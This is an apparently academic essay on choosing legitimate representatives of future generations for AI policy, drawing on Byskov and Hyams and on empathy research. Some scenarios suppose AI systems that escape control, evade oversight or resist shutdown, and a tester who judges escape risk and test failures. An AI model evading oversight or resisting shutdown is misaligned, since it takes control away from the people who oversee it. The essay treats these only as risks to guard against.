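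The objection, applied to future generations, is that a representative is legitimate if she considers their interests fairly, whether or not they would have approved of her. Byskov and Hyams take no position on whether Dworkin is right, but argue that their tests work either way. Anyone who thinks that approval comes down to fairness has a further reason to accept their standard, because political representatives are widely thought to have a duty of trust towards the people they act for. That duty holds even towards people who never chose them, such as children.

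This reply rescues the tests but makes the standard of hypothetical acceptance largely redundant. A possible counterexample is an AI company's lobbyist who weighs future people's interests scrupulously. People in 2090 could still object that nobody with shares in the company should have spoken for them, just as a litigant may object to a judge with a stake in the case even if the verdict was correct. Dworkin could answer that a fair procedure already excludes such conflicts of interest, and he would probably be right. Hypothetical acceptance then looks more like a way of noticing unfairness than a separate source of legitimacy. It is still useful, because someone who imagines the complaints of people in 2090 may notice a conflict of interest that they would miss if they were only told to be fair.

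Future people will also disagree among themselves, so it is unclear whose approval counts. Byskov and Hyams come closest to addressing this in a note on voters who fall for charming or deceitful candidates. Future people might fall for them too, and then hypothetical acceptance would no longer lead to the similarity and motivation tests. Byskov and Hyams reply that some future people would choose the deceiver, but many others would choose somebody well placed to serve them. At worst, both candidates would be legitimate, and we would still have reason to prefer the one who would serve future people well, because we have duties to promote their interests.

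Requiring approval from only some future people doesn't solve the problem of disagreement, because among billions of people a few would approve of almost anyone. But people can accept the same representative without agreeing on policy, just as supporters of rival football teams accept the same referee if she knows the rules and hasn't bet on the match. Future people with very different values could likewise accept someone whose job was to keep their options open, but probably not all of them would accept someone with a mandate to decide whether they should be richer or more equal. Disagreement is therefore another reason to keep the representative's task narrow.

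Byskov and Hyams concede more than they need to in their reply about the deceiver. They allow that a fraud could be a legitimate representative, then rely on a duty to promote people's interests to avoid appointing him, which is close to deciding the matter by Dworkin's fairness. They could have made more of their own medical analogy. A surgeon who lies about the risks of an operation does not have valid consent, even if the patient signs willingly. Likewise, future people's approval should count only if they would still give it after learning the truth about the candidate, and few people would knowingly choose a deceiver.

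### When today's decision shapes tomorrow's approval

The decisions a representative advises on may shape what future people come to approve of. AI makes this problem much worse, and better information does not solve it.

A hypothetical government is choosing between two plans for AI tutors in all its schools. Under the fixed plan, a single system will teach every child for the next hundred years, and nobody will be able to change what it teaches about politics, including the lesson that the fixed plan was wise. Under the open plan, schools can switch tutors and each new parliament can revise the curriculum. Hall, who supports the fixed plan, and Ortiz, who supports the open one, both want to represent future generations in the decision.

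Suppose that under the fixed plan, 95 percent of people in 2100 would approve of Hall because their tutors taught them to, while under the open plan, 70 percent would approve of Ortiz. Selectors who ask whom people in 2100 would accept get a different answer for each plan, and the representative's job is to influence which plan is chosen. If they go by the size of the majority, Hall wins because of the indoctrination. By this standard, supporters of lock-in appear more legitimate the more complete the lock-in is. Unlike the non-identity problem, this problem would arise even if the same people were born under both plans.

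Climate planning is less exposed to manufactured acceptance, because people persuaded that a flood was nobody's fault will still notice that their homes flooded. *Criteria for Evaluating Mechanisms for Representation of Future Generations* (Lawrence and Reder, 2025) introduces "future legitimacy", which means assessing present institutions from the perspective of future generations at a time when climate change is predicted to be ravaging the planet. That perspective is useful because those generations would know how badly things had gone. After a successful lock-in by AI, the people best placed to know may have lost the ability to see anything wrong. Waiting for their actual approval would not help either. Campos mentions validation by the people concerned at some reasonable future time as one possible criterion of representation, but the tutors' former pupils would enthusiastically validate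 Hall in 2100.

The selectors cannot require approval that nobody has influenced, because every generation educates the next. Some theorists go further, arguing that being represented helps form people's interests and preferences. Any repair to the standard has to distinguish ordinary influence from the kind that makes approval worthless.

One repair is to count only approval that people form under free conditions. Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, makes a similar argument about living people. People's acceptance of a claim to represent them makes that claim democratically legitimate only if it is intentional and voluntary, without threats of violence or undue burdens. He would also examine whether there are many competing claims and real opportunities to contest them. High acceptance in a closed society is therefore weaker evidence of legitimacy than the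 same acceptance in an open one. This repair would exclude Hall's 95 percent, since the people behind it never heard another view.

This standard adds a second layer of guesswork. If the government adopts the fixed plan, nobody will live under free conditions, so the selectors would have to imagine what citizens would think if they had grown up differently. Selectors with strong opinions will tend to conclude that free people would agree with them. Still, defining free conditions takes fewer value judgments than choosing a full set of values. For example, one can say that pupils should be able to hear critics of the curriculum without saying what the pupils should conclude.

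A more cautious repair would require approval from people under both plans. This would block Hall, whom people under the open plan would presumably reject. But it would also block Ortiz, because the tutors under the fixed plan would teach children to despise him. Anyone designing a lock-in could use this requirement to veto all opponents in advance. It might still help in choosing someone who has not taken sides, such as a retired judge.

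Dworkin's approach suggests judging legitimacy only by people's interests, not their approval, so indoctrinated opinions would no longer matter. But people under the fixed plan may be healthy, rich and cheerful, and the selectors would need to explain what is wrong with those people's lives. The natural explanation is that these people cannot change an arrangement that governs them, which leads back to the democratic trusteeship that Thompson defends.

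Saward reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Where people cannot assess claims openly, he thinks it reasonable, as a second-best judgement, to favour those who are working to create conditions in which people could. His examples are Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who was killed for campaigning for marginalised groups, and Aung San Suu Kyi under military rule in Myanmar. Nobody could measure their support properly at the time. But someone who has fought for open conditions may not speak fairly for everybody once in power. In 2019 Suu Kyi went to the International Court of Justice to defend Myanmar against the charge of genocide against the Rohingya.

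The most workable repair combines the condition of freedom with Thompson's concern for control. Approval should count only if the people who give it could have withheld it. The selectors can judge this by whether a candidate's proposal would leave people in 2100 able to hear objections to the policy, reverse it, and replace whoever then speaks for later generations. Ortiz passes this test, but Hall fails it, whatever her approval rating would be, because her proposal includes a clause that forbids anyone to change her curriculum. If she sincerely believes that free people would love the curriculum, she can propose it without that clause.

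This repair rules out some candidates but gives no way to choose among the rest. Two people might both want to preserve future people's control, but one might understand AI far better or be far less likely to take a bribe. Choosing between them requires the similarity and motivation tests.

### Applying the standards to a vacant seat

The four standards require different work from the selectors and tend to favour different kinds of applicant.

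| Standard | What the selectors have to do | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate representation | Decide which experiences or public commitments would connect a candidate with people decades from now | Affected publics, and advocacy bodies with a long record |
| Audience recognition | Publish the rule by which the agency will recognise someone, and apply it to everyone | Bodies that officials already know, such as safety institutes and established charities |
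| Indicative representation | Write a narrow brief, protect the post from political pressure and arrange outside scrutiny | Safety institutes and offices for future generations |
| Hypothetical acceptance | Give reasons why free and informed future people would approve, and examine knowledge, experience and motive | In climate planning, communities already suffering harm; for AI, no obvious group |

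The selectors can use more than one row. Recognition is a practical necessity, because a representative can't help anyone if the agency refuses to hear her. Pettit's conditions are good advice on how to design the post. A surrogate's experience or record is evidence of how well she would do the job. But whether an applicant has the moral standing to speak for people in 2090 depends on whether they would have good reason to object to her. Hypothetical acceptance, with the condition that approval be free and informed, comes closest to testing this.

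Companies may complain that someone chosen by this standard will be biased against the living. Byskov and Hyams have a good reply. Their standard determines who speaks for future people, but it does not require policy to follow whatever those people would want. The balance between generations should be set in the design of the institution, for instance by how many votes each side has. The agency can therefore give patients and companies their own seats, but it should not let them veto the person who speaks for people in 2090.

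Selectors should also choose their standard before they open the applications. The safety tester would do best under Pettit's standard, the translator probably under Mansbridge's, and the head of the charity under Rehfeld's if he has attended the relevant meetings long enough to be recognised there as a representative. If the standard is still open, selectors who already have a favourite could find a respectable theory to justify nearly any choice.

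## Testing what a candidate knows about future people's lives

The translator who has applied for the agency's seat can appeal to the experience part of the similarity test by saying that she knows what AI does to people because she lost her living to it. The safety tester can appeal to the knowledge part by saying that he knows what AI could do because his job is to try to make models misbehave.

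Byskov and Hyams call their climate version of the test the epistemic criterion. A candidate can meet it through experience of either climate damage or hazards that climate change will probably worsen. Someone who has lived through a cholera outbreak could therefore qualify, even if scientists cannot link that outbreak to climate change.

### Restating the criterion for AI

Simply replacing "climate change" with "AI" does not work. A man whose bank's software wrongly refused him a mortgage has lived with a harmful effect of AI, but this tells him little about a world in which nobody can switch AI systems off. A more useful version would be:

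A legitimate representative of future generations in a decision about AI must have a reasonable understanding of how that decision could lead to a particular long-run harm. If living people have experienced something relevantly similar to that harm, the representative must also have experienced it or have a duty to consult people who have.

This version refers to a particular harm because the harms AI does today may have little in common with those that would last. It also requires understanding because AI experts disagree about what is coming far more than climate scientists do, so it is risky to rely on advisers for all the foresight. It makes the experience requirement conditional because otherwise nobody could represent future people on dangers that no one has lived through.

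Byskov and Hyams would probably object most to consulting others, because they think people can reliably learn what such harms feel like only by going through something similar.

### Why lived experience ranks above expert advice

Byskov and Hyams distinguish scientific knowledge, which researchers produce by shared methods, from experiential knowledge, which people gain through practice and what happens to them. They rank experiential knowledge higher because advisers can't supply it as easily, and a representative without it may miss subtle facts that matter to policy. For example, a hydrologist can tell a planning committee how high the water will rise, but someone who has lived through a flood may know that her neighbours refused to leave because the shelter did not take dogs.

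The ranking therefore depends on what a representative can learn from other people. The case for it would be weaker if expert advice were unreliable, or if people could convey their experience well enough in conversation.

Byskov and Hyams's argument draws on standpoint theory, a view from feminist philosophy, for which they cite a 2019 article by the philosopher Briana Toole. According to this theory, people's social position affects what they can know, and people with little power often understand things the powerful overlook. A cleaner, for instance, has to learn her employer's habits to keep her job, while the employer can get by without knowing hers. Byskov and Hyams conclude that men alone cannot properly represent women, and white people alone cannot properly represent ethnic minorities.

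The criterion applies to each representative, but these examples suggest only that a group of representatives should include some people with the relevant experience. Byskov and Hyams have some sympathy for the stronger view that men cannot represent women at all, but they do not argue for it.

Standpoint theorists also usually hold that people have to achieve the insight by thinking about their position, often together with others who share it. Losing a job to AI therefore does not by itself teach anyone how AI shifts power. The theory is also about positions in an existing society, and the translator does not share a position with somebody living in 2090 the way cleaners share one with each other. At best she has been through something similar, and whether that improves her understanding is partly an empirical question.

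### Does similar experience make people more accurate?

In 2010, the psychologist Sara Hodges and her colleagues showed videotapes of new mothers to 20 women who had never been mothers, 20 who were pregnant for the first time and 20 who had just had their first child. Women whose experience was closer to the mothers' felt more concern for them but were no more accurate about what the mothers had been feeling. The viewers who were new mothers themselves tended to project their own experiences onto the women on the tapes. The extra concern may still matter for a representative's motivation, which is a separate test.

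Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, point out that this study was small, and they expected larger ones to show that experience helps. They found the opposite in their own four studies, which had 803 participants in total. Americans recruited online watched short videos of young women describing something painful from their own lives, such as a cheating partner or a parent's illness. The participants rated how strongly the speaker had felt each of ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. Participants who reported a similar experience were less accurate, with a pooled association of −0.37, where zero means no relationship. In the final study, participants with similar experience also felt more distress as they watched, which accounted for part of their lower accuracy. In two of the studies, the researchers asked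 participants to predict the result, and 77 and 81 percent thought that similar experience would help.

These results are weaker evidence against the value of lived experience than they seem. The studies did not assign experiences at random, so people who had been through a similar event may have differed from the rest in other ways. The questions about familiarity and emotion also used the same scale from 0 to 6, so participants who habitually pick high numbers might have looked both more experienced and less accurate. A variation in the second study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Some participants rated how they themselves would feel before they rated the speaker, and their total error across the ten emotions averaged 19.8 points, against 18.5 for those who rated the speaker first. Thinking about oneself first therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

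Mindful's *Try walking a mile in someone else's shoes* reports a study by Kang that supports the same conclusion. Participants who shared the speaker's experience were worse at judging her emotions and remembered fewer details of her story.

The psychologists Haotian Zhou, Elizabeth Majka and Nicholas Epley found much better results for experience in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*. In their first experiment, 12 people rated their feelings about 50 pictures, some pleasant and some very unpleasant, while a webcam filmed their faces. Another 73 people then guessed the ratings after seeing the pictures, the films or both. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Understand Others’ Minds, ‘Being’ Them Beats Reading Them*, those who saw the pictures were much more accurate than those who saw only the films, and seeing both was no better than seeing the pictures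 alone.

The two sets of findings are compatible. When Zhou's guessers judged other people, they were in the same situation as those people. Israelashvili's participants had only a memory of a situation they considered similar, and that memory could differ from the speaker's story in ways they did not notice. A representative of future generations is always in the position of Israelashvili's participants. The translator, for example, would have to judge the lives of people in 2090 from her memory of losing her work, because she cannot experience their situation herself.

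Trying to imagine future people's lives seems to help a candidate little in understanding them. In *Perspective mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt another person's perspective gives them more insight into that person. According to Israelashvili and colleagues, people spent longer on their judgments but did not become more accurate. Quartz's *There’s only one way to truly understand another person’s mind* adds that they became more confident. Talking to the other person about their opinions first did improve accuracy.

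The best reason for allowing consultation in the AI version of the criterion is that a representative can interview living people who have been through the nearest equivalent to future people's situation. Selectors should also ask candidates who have been through it themselves how other people reacted differently, because a candidate who can only describe her own reaction may assume that everyone shares it.

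### Do leaders who share a group's traits serve it better?

Guessing a stranger's emotions is a small part of a representative's work. Political scientists have studied a more relevant subject, descriptive representation, which means representation by people who share a group's traits.

The best-known evidence comes from India, where a constitutional amendment required states to reserve a third of village council headships for women. Officials in effect chose the councils at random by taking every third one on a list. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, compared councils with and without reserved headships, 265 in all, in West Bengal and Rajasthan. They used villagers' formal requests and complaints to measure what women and men wanted. Women in both states raised drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal, villages where the headship was reserved for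 a woman had an average of 23.8 new or repaired water facilities, against 14.7 elsewhere. In Rajasthan the figures were 7.3 and 4.7.

In West Bengal, where road building was an important source of paid work for women, women complained about roads more often than men did, and roads were in better condition under female heads. In Rajasthan, where men travelled far for work and women did not, men complained about roads more often, and roads were slightly worse under female heads. If women were simply better administrators, roads should have been in better condition under female heads in both states.

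Chattopadhyay and Duflo also checked whether female heads paid more attention to what women in a particular village had asked for, and found that they did not. Female heads served women better because they wanted the same things themselves. They still did so in West Bengal, where they had less schooling and political experience than the male heads.

Later research on women leaders mostly supports this. J-PAL's *Improving women's representation in politics through gender quotas* reviews eleven randomized evaluations in Afghanistan, Lesotho and India and finds that quotas increased the public goods that female voters prefer. *Female Political Representation and Substantive Effects on Policies* (Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca, 2020) likewise concludes that having more women in office improved public goods in developing countries.

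Caste quotas had less effect. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, studied Indian councils where the state had reserved the presidency for members of disadvantaged castes and tribes. Kopas, in *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, reports an estimated increase of 1.6 percentage points in the share of people from these groups who received a job or benefit from the council, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Belonging to the president's party seemed to matter more, perhaps because parties in these villages included several castes and paid for the campaigns.

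A Canadian study helps explain when sharing a trait with people makes it easier to predict their views. Franceschet, Lucas and Rayment (2024), in *Do Women Politicians Know More about Women's Policy Preferences?*, surveyed 3,750 citizens about four local issues, including taxes and climate change. They also asked 867 local politicians to predict the views of an imaginary constituent, a man or woman aged 35 or 65. Female politicians were no better than male ones at predicting what women wanted. But politicians of either sex were about 37 percentage points more likely to be right when they held the constituent's view themselves.

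A shared trait therefore seems to help mainly when it brings shared priorities and the leader is free to act on them. Selectors should care less about what happened to a candidate than about what it led her to want, and whether people in 2090 are likely to want it too. A woman who had spent years carrying water could be confident that her neighbours would still need water in the future. Someone who has spent a year trying to reverse an automated decision may have come to want an official with the power to change such decisions, and people in 2090 will probably want that too.

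Politicians who are right only because they happen to share people's views will be wrong when they don't share them, and future people can't correct them. In the 1990s Allen Tough, a writer on the future, imagined five people living decades later and wrote a letter of advice from them to the present. The independent scholar Kevin Jae argues that Tough merely assumed future people would want what his contemporaries wanted. In a much uglier example, John Gibson, who may well have believed that he understood later generations, spoke in Canada's parliament in 1947 of a "solemn responsibility" to them to keep the country white.

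Jae concludes that no advance in knowledge will let us know the minds of future people. This is a good reason to distrust a representative who claims to know their tastes or politics. It is less of a problem for a trustee like Thompson's, who only protects future people's power to decide.

### How the AI case differs

Climate victims already live with a milder form of the future harm, since much of the expected damage comes from more frequent and severe versions of familiar disasters. Even their experience is an imperfect match, because climate change could also bring events with no recent parallel, such as the collapse of a major ocean current.

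How closely a candidate's experience can match future people's lives depends on the AI outcome. Someone who lost benefits to an automated system's decision and cannot find an official with the authority to restore them has experienced a small version of a slow and lasting loss of human influence. Permanent loss of control has only weak parallels today, because people who lose control of a machine usually regain it or someone else switches it off. Extinction has no parallel, because no survivor of a disaster can describe what it is like for everyone to die, so selectors can use only the knowledge part of the test.

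Climate victims also have some foresight of their own. A farmer on a river delta may have watched the water rise for thirty years, and her experience fits what scientists predict for the next thirty. The translator has seen what models already on the market can do, but she can learn little from them about a model that a company is still training. To judge whether that model could evade oversight or resist being switched off, she would need technical training and access to it. The people with both mostly work for AI companies, research groups and safety institutes, and few of them have lost influence to AI. The knowledge and experience parts of the test therefore favour different people.

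Byskov and Hyams's usual remedy, appointing advisers, works less well for AI risk. Climate advisers agree about the basic science, so a representative can rely on them without being able to check their work. AI advisers disagree, so a representative who knows nothing about AI would have to choose between them by how confident or well-mannered they are.

Specialists' forecasts also involve value judgments. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that rivals human intelligence) rests on a view, often unstated, about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A forecaster who watches for that threshold may pay little attention to AI that takes over the unpaid work of raising children,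 though such AI could do more to change the values the next generation grows up with.

This gives people without technical training a legitimate role in deciding which outcomes specialists should look for, but it does not qualify them to judge whether a particular model can copy itself onto other computers. Selectors should not accept a job title as proof that a candidate can make that judgment. They can ask the candidate to explain step by step how the decision could lead to the harm, and what evidence would change their mind. They can also ask for predictions about AI that the candidate wrote down some years ago, and check how many came true.

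### A procedure for rating candidates

Selectors can apply the test in four steps:

1. Describe the scenario in a sentence or two, saying what people lose, how quickly, and whether they could get it back.
2. Find the living experience that comes closest to being born into that situation.
3. List the likenesses and differences that matter for the decision.
4. Rate each candidate's knowledge and experience separately as strong, partial, weak or none, with a written reason.

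The second step refers to being born into the situation because future generations will not remember the world before it. Knowledge and experience are rated separately because an average would hide what a candidate lacks. Someone with strong knowledge and no experience would get the same average as someone middling in both. Both candidates need people to consult, but the second also needs better advisers.

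**Slow loss of influence.** A government plans to hand over benefit decisions, then tax collection, then most policing to AI systems over twenty years. In the scenario, by 2080 people can still vote and complain, but the state no longer needs their work or taxes, and their complaints change little. The selectors consider the translator and a new applicant, Haddad, who was born in a small state funded by its oil revenue and left at forty.

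| Feature of life in 2080 | The translator | Haddad |
|---|---|---|
| The economy has little need of people's work | Yes, but only in her trade | Partly, since the oil industry employed few people |
| The state does not need people's taxes | No | Yes |
| Complaints to officials change little | No, she can still write to her representative and vote | Yes |
| People have never known anything else | No | Yes, until he left |
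| People have nowhere else to go | No, she can retrain or move | No, he emigrated |

Haddad's experience is closer on most points, although it had nothing to do with AI. He and the translator both had a way out, so neither should be rated "strong". "Partial" is reasonable for him and "weak" for her. In climate planning, Byskov and Hyams regard people who can easily adapt to the damage as less suitable than people who cannot. By the same reasoning, Haddad's rating should fall if his family was rich enough to get whatever it needed from officials, because he may never have felt how little his complaints counted.

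The knowledge ratings are less predictable. The safety tester gets "partial" because he knows what AI systems can do but has never studied how governments behave once they stop needing taxpayers, which also matters in this scenario. Haddad has watched such a government for forty years but may know nothing about AI, so he gets "weak" until he shows otherwise. An economist who had studied public finance and learned how AI models work might do better than either.

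**Sudden loss of control.** The agency has to decide whether a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor after 60 days or must wait a year. In this scenario, AI systems spread beyond anyone's control within a few weeks, and nobody born afterwards can shut them down or overrule them.

People born after a loss of control would never live through the loss itself. Someone born under the dictatorship that followed a military coup therefore comes closer to their experience than a citizen who woke up to the coup, because she grew up with rulers whom nobody she knew had chosen or could remove. People who have suddenly lost control of something, such as that citizen or a pilot who has struggled with a faulty autopilot, do know how little time there may be to react, but the pilot's emergency ended within minutes.

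The differences are still large. Dictators die, they depend on soldiers who may desert, and other countries may shelter their opponents. AI systems that have spread around the world need not have any of these weaknesses. The woman from the dictatorship therefore gets "weak" for experience, and that experience could even mislead her if she expects the AI systems to have the weaknesses of a human regime.

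The decision depends mostly on knowledge. The tester gets a "strong" rating if he can explain how the new model might escape, which tests would detect this and how often such tests have missed something. If he can only report that the model passed, he gets a "partial" rating. In this scenario he is still a better choice than the woman from the dictatorship, but before the agency decides, he should ask her what her parents' generation could have done to keep the power to remove its rulers.

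## Testing a candidate's motive and keeping it in check

A safety tester may understand how a new model could escape and still advise the agency to let the company go ahead, because he hopes to work for the company next year. *The Politics of Non-Existence* (Setälä 2024) distinguishes two ways of failing future people. Misrepresentation means getting their interests wrong through ignorance, bias or poor judgment. Negligence means not giving those interests proper weight, which Setälä treats as a problem of motivation.

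Decision-makers can be negligent by never raising the matter or by not bothering to find out what a policy would do. They are most obviously negligent when they hear a good argument on behalf of future people, accept that it is relevant, and ignore it because a lobby or most voters object. The tester could be negligent in the same ways if he left loss of control off the agenda, skipped a tedious test, or mentioned the danger in his report and then voted with the company.

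The two failures often occur together. A forecast may be wrong because the representative didn't check it, and Setälä also counts deliberately slanted claims as misrepresentation, although they come from a bad motive. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better information helps a representative who is mistaken but does little for one who doesn't care, and it may make a dishonest one more persuasive.

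### Why experience might be a sign of motive

Byskov and Hyams do not mind where a representative's motivation comes from, and give a desire to reduce injustice or suffering as examples. The motivation is hard to verify because a good actor will give the same answers in an interview as a sincere person.

Byskov and Hyams's solution is to look for shared experience instead. Step by step, the argument is:

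1. People who have been through a hardship tend to feel empathy for others who face it.
2. People who feel empathy for a group tend to want to help it for its own sake.
3. So people who have been through something like future people's hardship tend to want to help future people.
4. Selectors can verify a hardship more easily than a feeling.
5. So selectors who want real motivation should prefer candidates who have been through the hardship.

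The translator can prove that she lost her work, for example with tax returns, but she can't prove her motive. Once a seat requires having lost a job to AI, ambitious people who meet that requirement will apply along with sincere ones. How much selectors can learn about a candidate's motive from tax returns depends on how strongly hardship leads to empathy, and empathy to helping others.

### From empathy to help

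The psychologist Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis holds that empathic concern (feeling sympathy, compassion or tenderness for someone in need) makes people want to improve that person's welfare as an end in itself. The rival view is that people help to feel good about themselves, win praise or stop feeling bad. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson reports that 35 years of experiments have given his hypothesis quite strong support, though he concedes that nobody can be sure of having ruled out every selfish explanation.

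In an experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues, which Batson describes, participants could give someone help that would do the person good in the short term. Some participants learned that the help might harm the person later, and among them, those whom the researchers had led to feel empathic concern helped less. Concern seems to have made them think about what was good for the other person, which a representative needs to do when a popular use of AI causes harm decades later.

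Not everything people call empathy has this effect. Batson distinguishes concern for others from imagining oneself in their place, which can lead to concern but can also leave people absorbed in their own reactions. The psychologist Eric Stocks, replying to Batson, adds that people who imagine themselves as the victim typically come to feel the victim's distress, and help only if they have no easier way to relieve it. When the victims are future people, it is always easier to stop thinking about them. This matters for candidates chosen for what they have suffered, because Israelashvili and colleagues found that people who watched someone describe a painful event felt more distress if they had been through something similar.

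### From hardship to empathy

The evidence that hardship produces empathy is weaker. Byskov and Hyams cite two studies of empathy with rape victims by the psychologist Mark Barnett and his colleagues. One of them, *Similarity and empathy* (1986), is three pages long. *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* (Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes an early study of this kind, in which participants listened to a conversation between a rape victim and her therapist. Those who had experienced abuse themselves felt more empathy for her.

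*Sexual Victimization Experience Predicting Empathy with an Unspecified or Date Rape Victim* (Santoriello and Osman, 2019) gives a better idea of the size of the effect than the earlier work. It analysed answers from 194 female students, of whom 99 had experienced some form of sexual victimization, from unwanted contact to rape. On a scale from 1 to 5, these women's empathy with a rape victim averaged about 3.9, against 3.66 for the others. Experience accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman with such experience would score higher than a randomly chosen woman without it about six times in ten, compared with five by chance. The women rated themselves on statements such as finding it easy to take a rape victim's perspective, so some of the difference may reflect confidence.

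Other results are mixed. Yaghoubi Jami and colleagues showed 33 students pictures of strangers in pain. The 18 who had lost someone close to them reported being better able than the others to imagine the situation of people in psychological pain, such as grief, but they did not feel more for them. *Blaming the Victim of Acquaintance Rape*, a review of research, finds little evidence that people's own experience of sexual victimization affects how much they blame the victim. *Would victims blame victims?* describes two experiments that created such an experience in the laboratory. In one, women who had just been sexually objectified blamed another victim of objectification less than women who had been treated well did. In the other, the victim was a Hollywood actress in a talk-show interview from several years earlier, and the direct effect disappeared. This may be partly because she was remote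 from the participants, and people living in 2090 are even more remote from us.

Batson thinks empathic concern for strangers grows out of parental care, not out of seeing others as similar to oneself. He and his colleagues asked female students to read about a volunteer who was helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. In different versions of the story, Kayla was a student at their university, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most like themselves but felt the least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern was 4.25 for the student, 4.84 for the puppy, 5.22 for the dog and 5.42 for the child. This suggests that a candidate who has never lost anything to AI could care about future people in the way that adults care about other people's children. But the experiment did not compare readers who had broken a leg with those who had not,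 so shared experience may still matter.

### When hardship makes people harsher

Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, accept that people who have been through a hardship are usually kinder to others going through it. Batson, for instance, found in 1996 that people who had had acne felt more for an adolescent with acne. But Ruttan and colleagues suspected that this kindness would vanish if the other person failed to cope, and they tested this with several hardships. The table gives participants' average compassion on a scale from 1 to 7, except for the memory test, where it gives their willingness to rehire the person.

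| Hardship | Participants | Person judged | Judges who had been through it | Judges who had not | Judges still going through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plunge into icy water | 54 | A man who backed out | 3.54 | 4.60 | not tested |
| A tiring memory test | 135 | An employee too tired to finish | 4.36 | 4.71 | 4.98 |
| Unemployment | 227 | A jobless man who started selling drugs | 4.36 | 4.78 | 5.15 |
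| Bullying | 323, across all versions of the story | A bullied student who attacked others | 4.89 | 5.43 | not tested |
| Bullying | the same study | A bullied student who kept enduring it | 5.98 | 5.68 | not tested |

In every case where someone failed to cope with a hardship, the people who had already come through it were the harshest judges. They were slightly kinder only to the student who was coping, and that difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Ruttan and colleagues explain the harshness by arguing that people remember getting through a bad time but cannot easily recall how it felt, so it seems easier in hindsight. In the unemployment study, people who had found work again rated unemployment as easier to overcome than did people still looking for work or people who had never been unemployed.

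The differences are moderate, and all the participants judged people in short stories. The researchers could not randomly assign participants to years of bullying or unemployment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the memory test, which did use random assignment, showed the same pattern. Hardship probably does not simply lower people's tolerance for failure, because participants' own history of bullying made no difference in a version of the bullying story where the student's violence came from grief over a dead sibling.

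These findings count against Haddad, who escaped his oil-funded state by emigrating. If people in 2080 have stopped complaining to officials because it never works, he may think they should try harder, as he did. The translator may judge them more gently if she is still looking for work than if she has built a new career. But a candidate who is still struggling has urgent needs that may compete with those of people in 2080.

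Selectors are likely to miss this problem. Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which teacher would be more lenient towards the bullied student who turned violent, and 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying. The team notes in Quartz's *The science of empathy* that many social programmes use advice from people who have lived through addiction or poverty, and warns that such experience does not guarantee empathy.

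### Empathy favours people with faces

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in his 2016 book *Against Empathy* that empathy leads to favouritism and that a more reasoned compassion would be fairer. Byskov and Hyams mention this objection in a note but do not answer it.

*Feeling Emotions for Future People* (Sacco and Andina, 2023) collects evidence supporting Bloom's view. In one experiment, people were willing to give almost twice as much towards a drug for a sick child when they knew her name and age and had seen her photograph. They would even pay more to save her than to save eight anonymous children. In a 1995 experiment by Batson and his colleagues, participants heard about a terminally ill girl waiting for treatment. The researchers led some of them to pity her, and three-quarters of that group moved her to the top of the waiting list, although they knew this would hurt children in worse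 condition.

If the institution's design balances the generations, a representative of future people may favour them, just as a lawyer favours a client. The risk is that empathy can lead the representative to favour people alive today instead. Sacco and Andina argue that people struggle to feel for future generations because nobody knows who they will be and because they seem so unlike us. The translator, by contrast, knows dozens of unemployed translators by name. Suppose the agency could recommend either a compensation fund paid for by taxes on AI companies or a rule that keeps people in charge of tax offices. She might choose the fund for her friends' sake, though the rule would do more for people in 2080.

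Empathy for one person can spread to a group. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) found that people became more positive about people with AIDS in general after being led to empathise with a young woman who had it. Empathy for a homeless man likewise improved attitudes towards homeless people. Sacco and Andina therefore recommend novels and films that give future people a story. Such stories could help a representative stay interested in the work, but they are a poor guide to policy because the writer chooses the characters and what happens to them. An AI company could imagine a girl in 2090 whom AI has cured of leukaemia, and a campaigner could imagine the same girl living under machines that nobody can switch off.

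A principle may be a steadier motive. Batson lists commitment to moral principles such as justice as a possible motive separate from both self-interest and altruism. A candidate who thinks it is wrong to take decisions away from later people does not need to picture any of them. Principles can also be faked, and people with strong ones may be rigid. Byskov and Hyams's criterion allows for this kind of motive, but because they rely on shared hardship, they would tend to overlook it.

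### Giving someone the job

A different approach, which researchers in Japan have developed under the name Future Design, is to give someone the role and see whether a motive follows. In a laboratory experiment that Kamijo and colleagues reported in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), groups chose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable one that left more for later groups. When some participants had the job of negotiating on behalf of future groups, 60 percent of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent when nobody did.

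Japanese researchers have also tried the method on real local policy. Setälä describes a trial by Hara and colleagues (2019) in which half the residents in a planning discussion took the role of future generations and wore special clothes for it. They imagined they had travelled forward in time without ageing, and argued for the interests of people living at that time. The exercise changed which policies the participants prioritised and brought out conflicts between present and future interests that they might otherwise have overlooked.

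None of these people had lived through the future they spoke for. If a role can change decisions this much, someone can be moved to press future people's case without the shared hardship that Byskov and Hyams rely on. Similarly, a public defender can fight hard for a client she would never have chosen and whose life is nothing like hers.

The experiments do not show that the participants came to care about future people. They may have just done what the researchers asked. That would be enough for the agency if the effect lasted, but a few sessions of discussion are weak evidence of how someone would behave in a five-year post. The participants also did not have to disappoint a minister, and they received no job offers from companies. Eyal and colleagues' experiments on perspective-taking suggest that playing a role does little to make people's picture of the future more accurate. In Setälä's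 terms, the role remedies negligence but not misrepresentation. She therefore wants it to be part of a discussion among a varied group, whose members can correct one another's ideas about the future.

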